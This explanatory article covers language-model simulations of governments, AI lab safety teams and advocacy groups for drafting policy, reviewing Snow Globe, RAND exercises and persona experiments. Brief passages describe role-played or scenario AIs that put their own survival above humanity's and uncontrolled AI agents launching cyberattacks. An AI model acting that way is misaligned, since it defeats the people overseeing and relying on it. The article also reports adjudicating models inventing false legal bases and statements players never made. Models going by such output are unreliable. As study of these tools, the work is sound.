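# Simulating national leaders, AI lab safety teams and advocacy groups with language models to draft policy

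## What do these simulations imitate, and what do they produce?

In a role-play simulation, participants act as named parties, such as a president, a company or a campaign group, and respond to events and to one another. Armed forces and research institutes have run such exercises with people for decades. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) traces one line of them to political games that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed in the 1950s. More recently, researchers, intelligence analysts and hobbyists have used language models to play some or all of the parties. The models write what their characters would say, propose and sign. These simulations produce statements, draft treaties and rules that no real government, company or group has agreed to.

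A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue the text a user supplies, called the prompt. Companies train models such as ChatGPT further to follow instructions in the prompt, which can include playing a part. A prompt might read: "You lead the safety team at a company that builds AI. The chief executive wants to release a new model on Friday. Write the memo you would send." The written description of the person or organisation is called the persona, and it may be one sentence or many pages long. It does not give the model access to anyone's private intentions. When a model plays a foreign minister, its information about that minister comes only from its training text and what the organisers supply.

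Many of the exercises that models now imitate are tabletop exercises, which are carried out through discussion, normally among people around a table. Others are called wargames, which are decision-making games about a conflict or crisis. Hogan and Brennen point out that a wargame can be about a political crisis or a disaster response instead of a war.

### Three exercises that people play

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far exceed human ability. Its tabletop exercise starts at the scenario's April 2027 point, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen a copy. According to the group's *About Us* page, the exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. The group has run more than 30 versions. Players have included congressional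 staff, journalists, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The AI researcher Steven Adler describes a game in which he played the AI. Other players took the roles of the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one man played the entire "AI safety ecosystem". Adler rolled dice to decide what his character valued, and the result was an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI grew more capable and the other players pursued their characters' goals while a facilitator oversaw the game. Having one person play every safety researcher, institute and campaign group is a drastic simplification, and human organisers made it without help from a language model.

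This exercise mostly produces experience, along with a collection of endings. Most games finish with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have ended in a world war. The AI Futures Project drew on more than a dozen exercises when it wrote *AI 2027*. This exercise starts from that scenario, so its endings provide little independent evidence that the scenario is right.

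Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has developed since 2019, is closer to a board game. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes people around a table with cards and dice, typically in four teams that represent governments, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. The introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, tell players to "try to embody the character and act as they may act". In each round, the teams choose actions and negotiate, and a game master works out the consequences. The person or model that does this is called the adjudicator. A game takes four to five hours, or about three in a shortened version. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the creators, told Axios that attempts at a shorter game had failed, and that people who play online tend to get distracted by their email.

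The main pattern that the developers of Intelligence Rising report across many games is a race between technology firms, which stress safety when they talk to governments and often neglect it internally. One online game also produced a "Singapore Agreement", negotiated by the American and Chinese players, under which each government would police research into new AI capabilities at its own country's company. When asked for a revised draft in a hurry, the Chinese player left out a line that committed China to a no-hacking agreement, and the American player signed without noticing.

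RAND's Day After AGI exercises are shorter and more sober. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Ten to 16 players play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Each run takes two hours and requires no preparation.

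The exercise has two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. An expert briefs the players, who ask questions, argue over goals and options, and recommend a course to the president. The second turn is set a week later and opens with an inject, the term for a new event that organisers introduce during play. The players learn that the attackers are AI agents that no one controls, then respond again and reconsider their first answers.

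Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts then write an after-action report. It lists the questions that players' decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the response plans they thought someone should write in advance. In Robot Insurgency, the players' response depended almost entirely on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They could not do both, so they asked for a faster way to trace such attacks.

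How much weight the exercise carries depends partly on who played. By the report's count, 17 of the 50 players across the four runs were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. One run had only one official among its twelve players. The instructions also required only "light roleplay", in which players represent the interests of an office and need not imitate anyone who has held it. That is a more modest aim than simulating a particular president, as many language-model personas are meant to do.

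RAND has since used the format widely. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of a second scenario, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page reports hundreds of simulations in total. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions using the method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight rival with few safeguards appeared. Anyone could download it, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer helped. Among other things, the officials wanted thresholds, agreed beforehand, for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. They also wanted their own means of testing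 a model, because during the game they had to rely on what its developer told them.

### Policy artifacts

A policy artifact is a document that a simulation produces, such as a joint statement, a draft treaty, a company safety rule or an open letter. The Singapore Agreement is one example. An after-action report doesn't count as a policy artifact, because analysts write it afterwards, in their own voice, about what the players did.

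Model play (the decisions and texts that language models produce in their roles) generates far more text than human play does. A person in a tabletop exercise can announce "we propose a treaty" and the game moves on, whereas a model asked for a treaty will write the whole document.

Each kind of actor has its typical documents. For a national leader they are statements, protests and treaty texts. Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, reports a November 2025 wargame in which ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. When Norway tried to board a Russian drilling platform in its waters, the model's reply included a formal protest to the UN Security Council. An AI company's safety team might produce an amended rule: where the old text gave outside testers two weeks with a new model before release, the new one gives them six and lets the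 head of safety halt the launch. An advocacy group might produce an open letter calling on the company to publish the test results, with a deadline and a list of intended signatories. (The last two examples are invented.)

Some simulations produce documents that have no real-world author to imitate. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), assemblies of six or seven characters played by language models drafted the fundamental rights, mutual obligations and red lines of an imaginary nation of AIs.

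### Why organisers want models in the seats

The first reason to use language models in these exercises is cost. Wolfe describes the usual practice, in which human experts play the adversary, as resource-intensive, hard to scale and limited by which analysts are available and by their biases. *Rehearsing the Future* criticizes tabletop exercises as expensive and mostly reserved for elite groups, and presents a free single-player version, built by hobbyists, that runs on AI.

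Speed is the easiest advantage to measure. Hogan and Brennen used Snow Globe, their software for running wargames with language models, to automate a tabletop exercise about an AI incident. A full game may take a small group of people twenty minutes or more, while the automated version finished in under a minute on a consumer graphics card. But a single model replaced the whole group, so the automated version left out the argument among players that takes up much of the twenty minutes.

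Speed also makes it easy to repeat a simulation. RAND's four runs of Robot Insurgency took two months, while a model can play the same crisis hundreds of times and show a spread of outcomes. Different groups of people bring different careers and opinions to each run, but a hundred runs of one model show how much that model's answers vary, which may be a good deal less than the real parties' answers would.

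Language models can also play roles that nobody suitable will fill. Serving heads of government, especially hostile ones, will not take part in a research exercise. The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025) reports that the Central Intelligence Agency spent two years developing a tool that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. Models can also simulate ordinary people, whom tabletop exercises leave without individual characteristics. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a design study on emergency planning, one participant complained that the usual tabletop exercise deals with "a kind of blank human".

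People can play some of the roles in these simulations. In a game from Contrary Research, inspired by *AI 2027*, five human teams negotiate and privately submit their decisions, and a model adjudicates.

### Four purposes, four standards of proof

The same transcript can be used to train people, generate ideas, forecast what real parties will do, or learn about the models that wrote it. If it works well for one of these purposes, that is weak evidence that it will work well for another.

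A simulation used for training needs human players, and it succeeds if they make better decisions afterwards. The model playing the other side has to be credible enough to make them think, but it doesn't have to portray that side accurately. In Wolfe's Arctic game, which was run to test the model rather than to train the attachés, the model playing Russia invented a legal basis for Russia's presence. The NATO players had to argue over how to answer a baseless but plausible claim, which is useful practice whatever Moscow would really have done. Learning still has to be measured, and the *Intelligence Rising* page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) lists surveys before and after play, observation during it and the facilitator's assessment.

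Idea generation needs even less fidelity, because the quality of a clause doesn't depend on who thought of it. *KITA AI* (2026) builds a roster of stakeholder personas for a policy question, has them debate and turns the transcript into a report. Its designers insist that the roster include the main conflicting voices, since later stages cannot restore one that was missing from the start. *OmouAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) lets a person join the debate and contest, revise or add to the personas' arguments. These simulations succeed if they produce options that competent people had missed and still find sound after scrutiny. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a CIA wargame of April 2025 in which three-quarters of participants said their AI assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Six people played,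 and three-quarters of six is not a whole number, so perhaps only four answered the survey. An unfamiliar suggestion may also be a bad one. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) concludes that simulated policy options should support decision-makers in early planning and never replace them.

A forecast that a government would sign a draft, or that a company would adopt a rule, needs much more support than fluent dialogue. The natural test is to hide the outcomes of past decisions and see whether the simulation predicts them. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. Its models see only evidence dated before each decision and must predict whether the policy passed, whom it affected, and whether it helped or harmed them. Wolfe's game used a weaker test,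 in which the attachés and outside specialists on Russia judged whether the model's conduct was plausible. Experts can rule out absurd behaviour this way, but they may find several incompatible responses to the same crisis plausible.

Researchers who study the models themselves don't need to show that the models resemble people. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) places model agents in situations from international-relations theory and examines their private reasoning, without claiming that they mirror human leaders or states. Such work does need experimental control, which means running the same scenario many times, changing one feature at a time, and testing more than one model. *Can AI agents make law?* ran 40 sessions with six models, with and without an authoritarian character in the assembly. Even sound results from such experiments may not apply to presidents. Showing that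 they do requires a comparison in which people and models receive the same scenario and options.

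## How is a simulation built and run?

Snow Globe, which Hogan and Brennen published in April 2024, is one design documented closely enough to follow step by step. They built it at IQT Labs, the research arm of In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that finds technology for American intelligence agencies. Most earlier wargames with language models gave the model a menu of moves. Two that Hogan and Brennen cite allowed 7 and 27 kinds of move. In Snow Globe, a player writes what it would do, much as a person at a tabletop exercise would say it aloud, and any action possible in real life is allowed. This lets a simulation produce a treaty or a company rule, but it also means that a person or a model has to decide what each move achieves, because there is no rulebook for that.

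### Agents, histories and prompts

Snow Globe consists of agents, parts of the program that receive and return text. A player agent represents one participant, and a team agent represents a group that must give a joint answer. The control agent is the moderator. It can draft the scenario, suggest key parties and write injects (new events introduced mid-game). During play it calls on each party in turn and adjudicates. Afterwards it answers questions about the game, such as whether anyone consulted a lawyer.

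The program keeps a record called the history, an ordered list of text entries, each labelled with the agent that produced it. The history is a player agent's only source of information about earlier rounds. In the simplest setup, all players share one history. If the designer wants some information to be secret, each player gets its own copy with some entries left out. For example, an intelligence report might appear in a president's copy but not in a rival's.

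On each player's turn, the program assembles a prompt from the history, the persona and a question. The standard question is "What action or actions do you take in response?", but the designer can substitute a narrower one, such as which wording the player would accept. The persona can be very short. In a crisis game that comes with the software, the set-up guide in IQT Labs' *Snow Globe* describes one player only as "the leader of Crimsonia", a fictional autocracy, and gives the leader one goal, to unify the Crimsonian people even if that means war. The model has to fill in how such a leader talks, what he fears and whom he listens to.

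Hogan and Brennen report that personas shift what players emphasise. In an exercise about information technology, a player cast as a data scientist was more likely to raise concerns about training data, and one cast as a lawyer about legal compliance. In their crisis game, hawkish goals led to armed conflict more often than dovish ones.

A team agent has no language model of its own. It passes the situation to each member, collects the answers and hands them to the member the designer named as leader, whose model writes one joint response. In this basic form, the members never read or rebut one another's answers, and nobody votes on the leader's text. If the leader's persona cares mostly about cost, the joint response may leave out a safety engineer's objection, which would then have no effect on the rest of the game. A designer who wants the members to debate has to add a step for it, for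 instance by sending the joint response back to them for another round. Teams can contain other teams, and one player can sit on several, so a defence minister could belong both to a cabinet and to an alliance council.

The program also randomises the model's output, so no two runs are the same. Hogan and Brennen defend this by arguing that real outcomes depend on many small details that no scenario lists, and that a single "correct" answer would be false precision. At the time, they preferred a version of Mistral 7B small enough to run on a gaming laptop. Organisations could therefore keep sensitive material on their own machines, but the model was far weaker than those available in 2026.

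The guide recommends a scenario of 200 to 600 words covering the place and time, the main actors and the event that sets off the crisis. Its second worked scenario retells the grounding of a Soviet submarine near a Swedish naval base in 1981. The guide renames Sweden "Glacia" and the Soviet Union "Taigastan", but it keeps the submarine's number, the name of the base, the names of three Swedish politicians and the press's nickname for the affair. A model with accounts of the incident in its training text could easily recognise it and reproduce the history instead of working out a response.

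There is some evidence that models repeat history instead of responding to events in the game. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) mentions a set of Napoleonic wargames in which the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that does this is of little use for learning how a government might handle a crisis that hasn't happened yet.

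### Turning plans into events

In an adversarial game, each player writes its plan without seeing the others' plans. The control agent then gives all the plans to its model and instructs it to "weave these plans into a cohesive narrative" of the next month, or whatever period the designer has chosen. The narrative goes into the history, and every player then treats it as what happened.

With that instruction alone, the narrative would tend to include only what the players set out to do. Real crises also include riots, accidents and defections that no leader ordered. Hogan and Brennen expected such events to be hard to generate, but found that the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" was enough.

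In their sample game, nearly everything that moves the story forward comes from the request for surprises, and very little from the leaders' decisions. Tyriana, a province of Azuristan whose people mostly belong to Crimsonia's main ethnic group, declares independence. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and both leaders have been told to avoid war at all costs. Each leader writes a long list of diplomatic and economic measures. The adjudicator's account begins by restating the two lists, as if every measure had gone ahead. It then adds surprises: several Tyrianan leaders defect to Azuristan, foreign governments threaten sanctions, and ethnic tension flares up elsewhere. It doesn't explain why anyone defected.

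The same transcript shows how errors spread. Crimsonia's player calls the province "Tyria" at one point, and the adjudicator's narrative repeats the wrong name. This slip is harmless, but a mistaken treaty date or troop number could enter the record in the same way, and every later prompt would include it.

Hogan and Brennen name two common faults in poor adjudications. The narrative may repeat itself from one move to the next, or it may depart from the players' stated plans, usually by inventing new ones. Invented plans are much worse for policy work. If the narrative has a minister accept inspections when the player never planned to, the other players will negotiate as though that were settled.

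The two authors warn against trying to remove all invention, because an adjudicator has to make up plausible events and does so with the same ability that produces false statements elsewhere. That is a fair defence of the defecting leaders, but not of attributing to a player things it never said. An adjudicator could be free to invent the weather and still keep to what the parties had said.

Snow Globe lets a person take the control role and adjudicate the game. Language models have also helped adjudicate exercises played by people. According to War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, a few seminars there used models to speed up adjudication during the 2026 academic year. Earlier games with strict rules and laborious adjudication had produced mixed results.

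A light human check may not catch much. In the Arctic game Wolfe describes, a gamemaster checked the moves of the model playing Russia for obvious errors and impossibilities before the NATO players saw them. Even so, the model based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a 1974 convention on safety at sea that doesn't provide for such zones, and the error went unnoticed until the Latvian attaché spotted it. The model also offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland.

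### One model in place of a group

Snow Globe's exercise about AI accidents adapts HAIWIRE, a card game that IQT Labs designed for people. In IQT Labs' *HAIWIRE Short Play Rules*, a group draws an incident card and has about two minutes to agree on a response. It then draws two, three or four inject cards, depending on the incident's colour, and revises its plan after each one. A ten-sided die determines whether the revised plan works. However good the plan is, a roll of 1 to 7 means failure, 8 or 9 means partial success and 10 means complete success. After a failure, the group has to carry the unsolved problem into the next card. In a longer version with five or more players, one can serve as the "Conscience of the Community" and assess how well the others dealt with the harm.

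In the automated version, where one player agent answers for everyone, the sample game opens with a company's chess-playing robot breaking its seven-year-old opponent's finger at a tournament. The model, writing as the company's management, responds with a six-point plan that starts with an apology and medical support, moves on to an investigation and a possible recall, and ends with long-term prevention. In the first inject, employees are furious because most of them learned about the accident online or from outsiders. The model adds four more points, including open staff forums and regular press releases.

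The first answer deals with people and institutions as well as the robot, which is why Hogan and Brennen call it well-rounded, but it reads like a checklist. Its measures involve no trade-offs. For example, nobody has to choose between apologising promptly and following a lawyer's advice to admit nothing. The published opening also has no die roll, so the plan never fails. A company could use such a list as a first draft of its accident procedure, but it would be a poor substitute for the 60-minute role-play for organisations in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), which is meant to put participants through hard decisions before a real failure occurs.

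A designer could restore some of what the group supplied by adding an engineer, a lawyer and a press officer as separate players, making them answer one another, and setting the die rolls so that most of their plans fail. Each addition would make the simulation slower, and speed was the automated version's main advantage.

### People playing with and against personas

Any player in Snow Globe can be human. A web page shows that person the prompt that would otherwise go to the model, and the program treats the reply like any other. A person can therefore face a model adversary or lead a team of model advisers. In December 2025 the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, published an account by Brennan and colleagues of a series of such games, in which people played both alongside and against personas. The account describes only the April 2025 game in detail. In that game, six people worked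 with one another and with personas acting as assistants to respond to a geopolitical crisis among countries with fictional names.

The organisers had changed the design after a preliminary play-test. At first they surveyed participants about what they wanted in an assistant and built a personalised persona for each. The personas turned out to behave much alike. The organisers also came to doubt that people could say what they wanted before seeing what was possible. For the April game they offered a fixed set of six instead:

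- the Pacifist and the Aggressor, which preferred the least and the most aggressive course;
- the Tactician and the Strategist, which looked to the short and the long term;
- Detail Oriented, which gave specific plans, and Big Picture, which stressed overall goals.

The play-test ran on Mistral 7B, whose knowledge stopped in 2022. Participants tried to use it to look up current events, probably because they were used to ChatGPT, and some grew frustrated with the whole exercise when that failed. So the organisers moved to the much larger GPT-4o and wrote a user guide with sample prompts.

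The players used their assistants throughout the game to understand the situation, find facts, have concepts explained, compare courses of action, organise information and write recommendations. The assistants' answers reflected their personas. When a player asked for military options, the Aggressor supplied a detailed list of military strategies. Another question, put to the Tactician, was about Ukraine and did not ask for a short-term view. The Tactician's answer covered both the short and long term but still steered the player towards Ukraine's immediate role.

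Participants rated the experience at 4.25 out of 5 on average, and all respondents agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate". Half said it could handle ambiguous prompts, and the rest were neutral. These figures are weak evidence because perhaps only four people answered, and it is hard to judge accuracy when much of the material concerns fictional countries. The paper's authors include Hogan and Brennen (the journal spells her name Brennan), who built the software, and present and former CIA staff who worked on the project. They describe no comparison group that played without assistants, so the survey can't show that the assistants improved anyone's decisions.

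The practical lessons are more valuable than the scores. Long answers, some of more than 1,000 words, put players off even when the content was useful. The player with by far the most experience of writing prompts varied the requests more, spent more effort refining the output and was the only one to ask an assistant for its sources and reasoning. Two people may therefore get quite different help from the same assistant.

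The choice of model also affected how closely a simulated character followed its persona. In tests, Mistral 7B often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation when its assigned character would not have negotiated. GPT-3.5, a larger model, did this less. The team found that larger models generally captured the nuances of a persona better, and that putting the written description directly into the prompt gave much more control. For some other games, the team had based personas on historical foreign leaders, using public information from sites such as Wikipedia about each leader's politics, style and way of making decisions.

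IQT Labs archived Snow Globe on 18 March 2026. Anyone can still read and copy the code, but the project's page no longer accepts changes. IQT Labs has archived many of its other projects too, so the decision may be unrelated to how well Snow Globe worked. A package called *Ice Orb* continues the design and includes the same two example games.

### Goals and penalties in the prompt

A designer also gives the players objectives, which may matter more than the description of who they are. League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. At first the model players set their own agendas, and the states avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations. The analysts then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states backed down again, this time without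 demonstrations. Finally, the analysts explicitly told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear use.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they present this result as a lead to follow up. Unlike in earlier, more violent games, their players had no assigned goals at first and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson can't say which difference mattered. If goals do turn out to drive escalation, designers who follow Snow Globe's guide will bias their games toward it, because the guide instructs them to give every player a succinct, outcome-focused goal.

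In Wolfe's November 2025 game, by contrast, the model was restrained. The organisers told ChatGPT how much weight to give each Russian institution and penalised escalation according to the average risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The model kept up steady pressure below the level of open war and never made a direct nuclear threat. Specialists on Russia found this too measured for the Kremlin. Wolfe suggests this happened because the model tends towards reasoned consensus and because the penalty rewarded caution.

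Other parts of that prompt also affected how the model played Russia. If NATO used force, the defence ministry's weight rose by only 0.1, too little to make Russia behave noticeably differently. The list of institutions included two civilian intelligence services but omitted the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, which may explain why there were fewer aggressive covert operations than the experts expected. The prompt gave Vladimir Putin's regime the most weight but did not describe how Putin makes decisions, so the model played Russia as a well-run bureaucracy. Russia seemed patient and calculating in the game's statements partly because of the organisers' instructions, which someone reading only the statements could not have known.

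### RAND's drafting loop

Snow Globe generates events and produces documents along the way. In *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (RAND, 2025), John Hollywood of RAND describes a method that starts from the document instead. The user writes a prompt that sets out the policy's objectives, the available resources, the risks to reduce and the needs of particular groups. Some of those groups appear as virtual stakeholders, personas that can review a draft.

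The stakeholders evaluate the current draft against their main concerns and suggest changes. The model accepts the suggestions that help the draft better meet the requirements overall, and writes a new set of provisions. The cycle then repeats with the new version.

Hollywood took the idea from metaheuristics, a family of search methods in operations research, the mathematical study of how to plan and allocate resources. These methods look for a good solution by making a series of changes and keeping those that help. The simplest kind is like climbing in fog by always stepping upwards, which leads to the top of a hill but not necessarily the highest one. A drafting loop that accepts only small improvements has the same weakness, because it can keep polishing a mediocre plan without ever reaching a better one that would require starting again.

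An ordinary search method uses a formula to measure whether a change helps. In this simulation, the language model plays the stakeholders, judges their satisfaction and revises the draft. It may judge them more satisfied with each version even if the draft comes no closer to what real police chiefs or residents would want.

Hollywood tried the loop on a strategy to reduce violent crime. He reports that the draft was substantially more detailed and better aligned with evidence than one he got by simply asking for it. The commentary gives no scores and mentions no outside readers. The extra detail is unsurprising after several rounds of requests for improvements, so the better fit with evidence is the more interesting claim and the one that most needs an independent check.

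Hollywood considers these drafts fit only to start a discussion within a larger process that people run, where the alternative is a blank page or the status quo. RAND's *The Well-Tempered AI Assistant for Policy Processes* (2025), the paper behind the commentary, likewise calls the work a first step. He proposes, for example, running the loop in policy workshops, where participants often have little or no part in writing the output. They could then object to a draft and see a revision in the same session.

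### An invented example

This example combines Snow Globe's agents with RAND's loop, and all its details are invented. A company is nine days from releasing a new AI model when its testers find that the model can take control of the pumps at a water-treatment plant, succeeding in 7 of 20 attempts. The prime minister, the company's head of safety and a coalition of campaign groups agree to negotiate a joint statement. A language model plays all three, and a control agent runs the game.

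| Party | Persona |
|---|---|
| Prime minister | You lead a country of 20 million people. You want to protect the water supply, keep the company from moving abroad and show results before parliament meets next week. |
| Head of safety | You run the company's safety team. You can advise against a release, but the chief executive decides. You want the fault fixed without giving attackers a recipe. |
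| Advocacy coalition | You speak for eleven campaign groups. You want outside testing and public results. You do not trust the company to judge its own model. |

The designer chooses what goes into the personas. The parliamentary deadline will make the prime minister push for speed, and it exists only because the designer included it. One agent speaks for all eleven campaign groups, so the simulation leaves out any disagreement among them. A team agent with several members would have kept some of that disagreement.

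The shared history states that the company has found a serious risk to water systems. Only the head of safety's private history contains the figure of 7 in 20.

The designer decides who knows what in the simulation. Here, the coalition can only ask for testing in general because it lacks the number that might have led it to demand a maximum success rate.

The opening draft contains this clause:

> The company will delay release until it has completed further safety testing.

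Then comes the inject. A newspaper reveals the finding, and a foreign competitor announces that it will release a similar model in ten days.

The designer chooses the inject, which is the news introduced during the simulation. Here it was news of a competitor, which makes delay look risky. News of poisoned water in a real town would have pushed the same three personas towards a ban.

The players respond without seeing one another's answers. The prime minister wants the national testing institute to examine the model and wants a date for the matter to end. The head of safety welcomes the institute but is wary of publishing anything soon. The coalition insists on publication and rejects any automatic release. The control agent turns these answers into three proposed changes, and each persona scores every change from −3 (unacceptable) to +3 (essential). RAND's loop leaves this judgement to the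 model and doesn't prescribe a scale, but numbers are used here because they make the consequences easier to see.

| Proposed change | Prime minister | Head of safety | Coalition | Total | Total if the prime minister counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institute must confirm that the safeguards work | +2 | +2 | +2 | 6 | 8 |
| The institute publishes its findings within 30 days | +1 | −1 | +3 | 3 | 4 |
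| The company may release after 60 days if the institute has not ruled | +2 | +1 | −3 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the designer gives the parties equal weight and accepts every change with a total above zero. The first two changes pass, and the control agent writes a new clause:

> The company will not release the model until the national testing institute has confirmed that its safeguards block the attack. The institute will publish its findings within 30 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

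The designer chooses the rule for accepting changes, and different rules can produce different statements from the same personas, answers and scores. If any negative score is a veto, the sentence about publication is removed. If the prime minister's score counts double, on the ground that governments make law and campaigners don't, all three changes pass. The statement then lets the company release the model if the institute doesn't respond within 60 days, which the coalition scored as unacceptable.

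The control agent, which has been told to include unexpected consequences, now narrates the next month. It reports that the institute has only two people who can run the test, a useful complication that none of the players had raised. It also reports that the coalition "warmly welcomed" the statement, though the coalition's player had written nothing like that.

The designer chooses who checks the narrative. If a person compares it with the players' answers, they will find the false report of the coalition's welcome and remove it. Otherwise the report enters the history, the coalition's player reads it in the next prompt, and the coalition may well become as satisfied as the narrative described.

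The designer chooses when to stop the simulation. If play ends here, the organisers have a joint statement with three signatories. In another round, the coalition might walk out over an institute with two testers.

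## Does a persona change what the model decides?

In the invented negotiation over the water system, the coalition's persona included an instruction not to trust the company, and the coalition rejected an automatic release. A real model with that persona might write distrustful prose but still accept the clause. If personas change only the prose, a joint statement with three signatories expresses only one model's opinion. Experiments on whether personas also change decisions have produced results that seem to conflict.

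### Doves and hawks

Hogan and Brennen tested whether personas change the model's decisions in their simulated crisis between Azuristan and Crimsonia over the province of Tyriana. They wrote two personas for each leader, a dove and a hawk. Azuristan's dove had to avoid war at all costs and preserve the country's sovereignty if possible, while its hawk had to preserve sovereignty even if that required a war. Crimsonia's personas had the same priorities, except that their goal was to unify the Crimsonian people rather than preserve sovereignty. Each pairing of personas was run 20 times, and each run had a single move covering one year.

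| Azuristan | Crimsonia | Runs with armed conflict | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | Dove | 1 of 20 | 0 to 25% |
| Dove | Hawk | 4 of 20 | 6 to 44% |
| Hawk | Hawk | 14 of 20 | 46 to 88% |

Hogan and Brennen give only the counts. The intervals here come from applying the exact binomial method to those counts. Each interval covers the underlying conflict rates that fit the count reasonably well. The intervals are wide because 20 runs is a small sample.

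Twenty runs of each pairing are enough to show that two hawks fight more often than a dove and a hawk. If both pairings had the same underlying rate, a gap as large as 4 fights against 14 would turn up about four times in a thousand. But 20 runs are too few to show that a pair with one hawk fights more often than a pair with none, because a gap as large as 1 against 4 would turn up by chance about a third of the time. If the true rates were 5% and 20%, it would take about 75 runs of each pairing to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

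Crimsonia's leader is a hawk in both of the last two rows, so the jump from 4 to 14 came from changing Azuristan's persona alone. Hogan and Brennen did not try a hawkish Azuristan against a dovish Crimsonia, so we can't tell whether it takes two hawks to start a war or only an Azuristan that is willing to fight for the province.

The result is less impressive than the jump suggests. The dove's persona tells the model to "avoid war at all costs", and war is the outcome the experiment counts, so a model that avoids it has mostly shown that it can follow an instruction. The control agent also decides whether fighting breaks out, so some of the effect may come from how a language model tends to finish a story about two belligerent leaders. Hogan and Brennen warn against relying heavily on the raw probabilities. The intervals reflect only random variation between runs, and another model or wording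 could give quite different rates.

### Pacifists and sociopaths

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, found no such effect in a wargame at Stanford University about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams of six American officials advising the president. A single model wrote each team's whole discussion and then selected the team's choices from a list of 21 possible actions over two moves.

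The prompt described each player's age, gender, professional background and other details. Changing the mix of backgrounds made no significant difference to any action. The researchers then described everyone on a team as "strict pacifists", or everyone as "aggressive sociopaths". This also made no significant difference in either move for any of the three models.

The experiment's size is unlikely to fully explain the null result. Each version of the simulation had 80 games, and elsewhere in the study the researchers detected a change of ten percentage points in how often a model chose an action. They could have missed a small effect of personality, but they are very unlikely to have missed one as large as Snow Globe's, where the conflict rate rose by 50 points.

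### Goals and character

One explanation for the disagreement is that Snow Globe's personas include a goal, while the Stanford ones only describe a character. "Aggressive sociopath," for example, describes a temperament but doesn't specify what an official should want done with an aircraft carrier off Taiwan.

The Stanford study contains some evidence that stated goals can change a model's decisions. Its briefing listed the president's priorities in order: protect the lives of American service members, limit damage to the carrier's strike group, and avoid escalating the crisis. Deleting these priorities changed the models' choices in the first move. With the priorities in the prompt, GPT-4 chose "Hold fire unless fired upon" 24 points less often than without them, GPT-4o chose it 10 points less often, and GPT-3.5 was 17 points more likely to fire at nearby Chinese vessels. Extreme characters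 had not changed the same models' choices in the same game.

But writing a goal into a prompt can change a decision in a direction the designer didn't intend. A list of priorities that included avoiding escalation made the models more likely to shoot, perhaps because the list ranked protecting service members higher. In the second move, the priorities made no significant difference.

Other differences between the two games could also explain the conflict. Each leader in Snow Globe had its own prompt and wrote its own plan freely. At Stanford, one model spoke for six people, so a pacifist's objections could easily disappear from the team's answer, and the model picked from a menu. The Stanford pacifists were also playing senior officials with orders from a president, and a human pacifist who agreed to play that part might set personal convictions aside too. A cleaner test, which neither team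 ran, would replace "strict pacifist" with "your goal is to avoid any use of force" in the Taiwan game and change nothing else.

Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, came closer. Their game, PERIL, resembles the board game Risk, in which players place armies on a map and try to conquer all of it. They selected fifty short, machine-written personas that differed as much as possible in traits such as strategic thinking and appetite for risk. One was a retired CIA officer, and another a young child laughing at a street performer.

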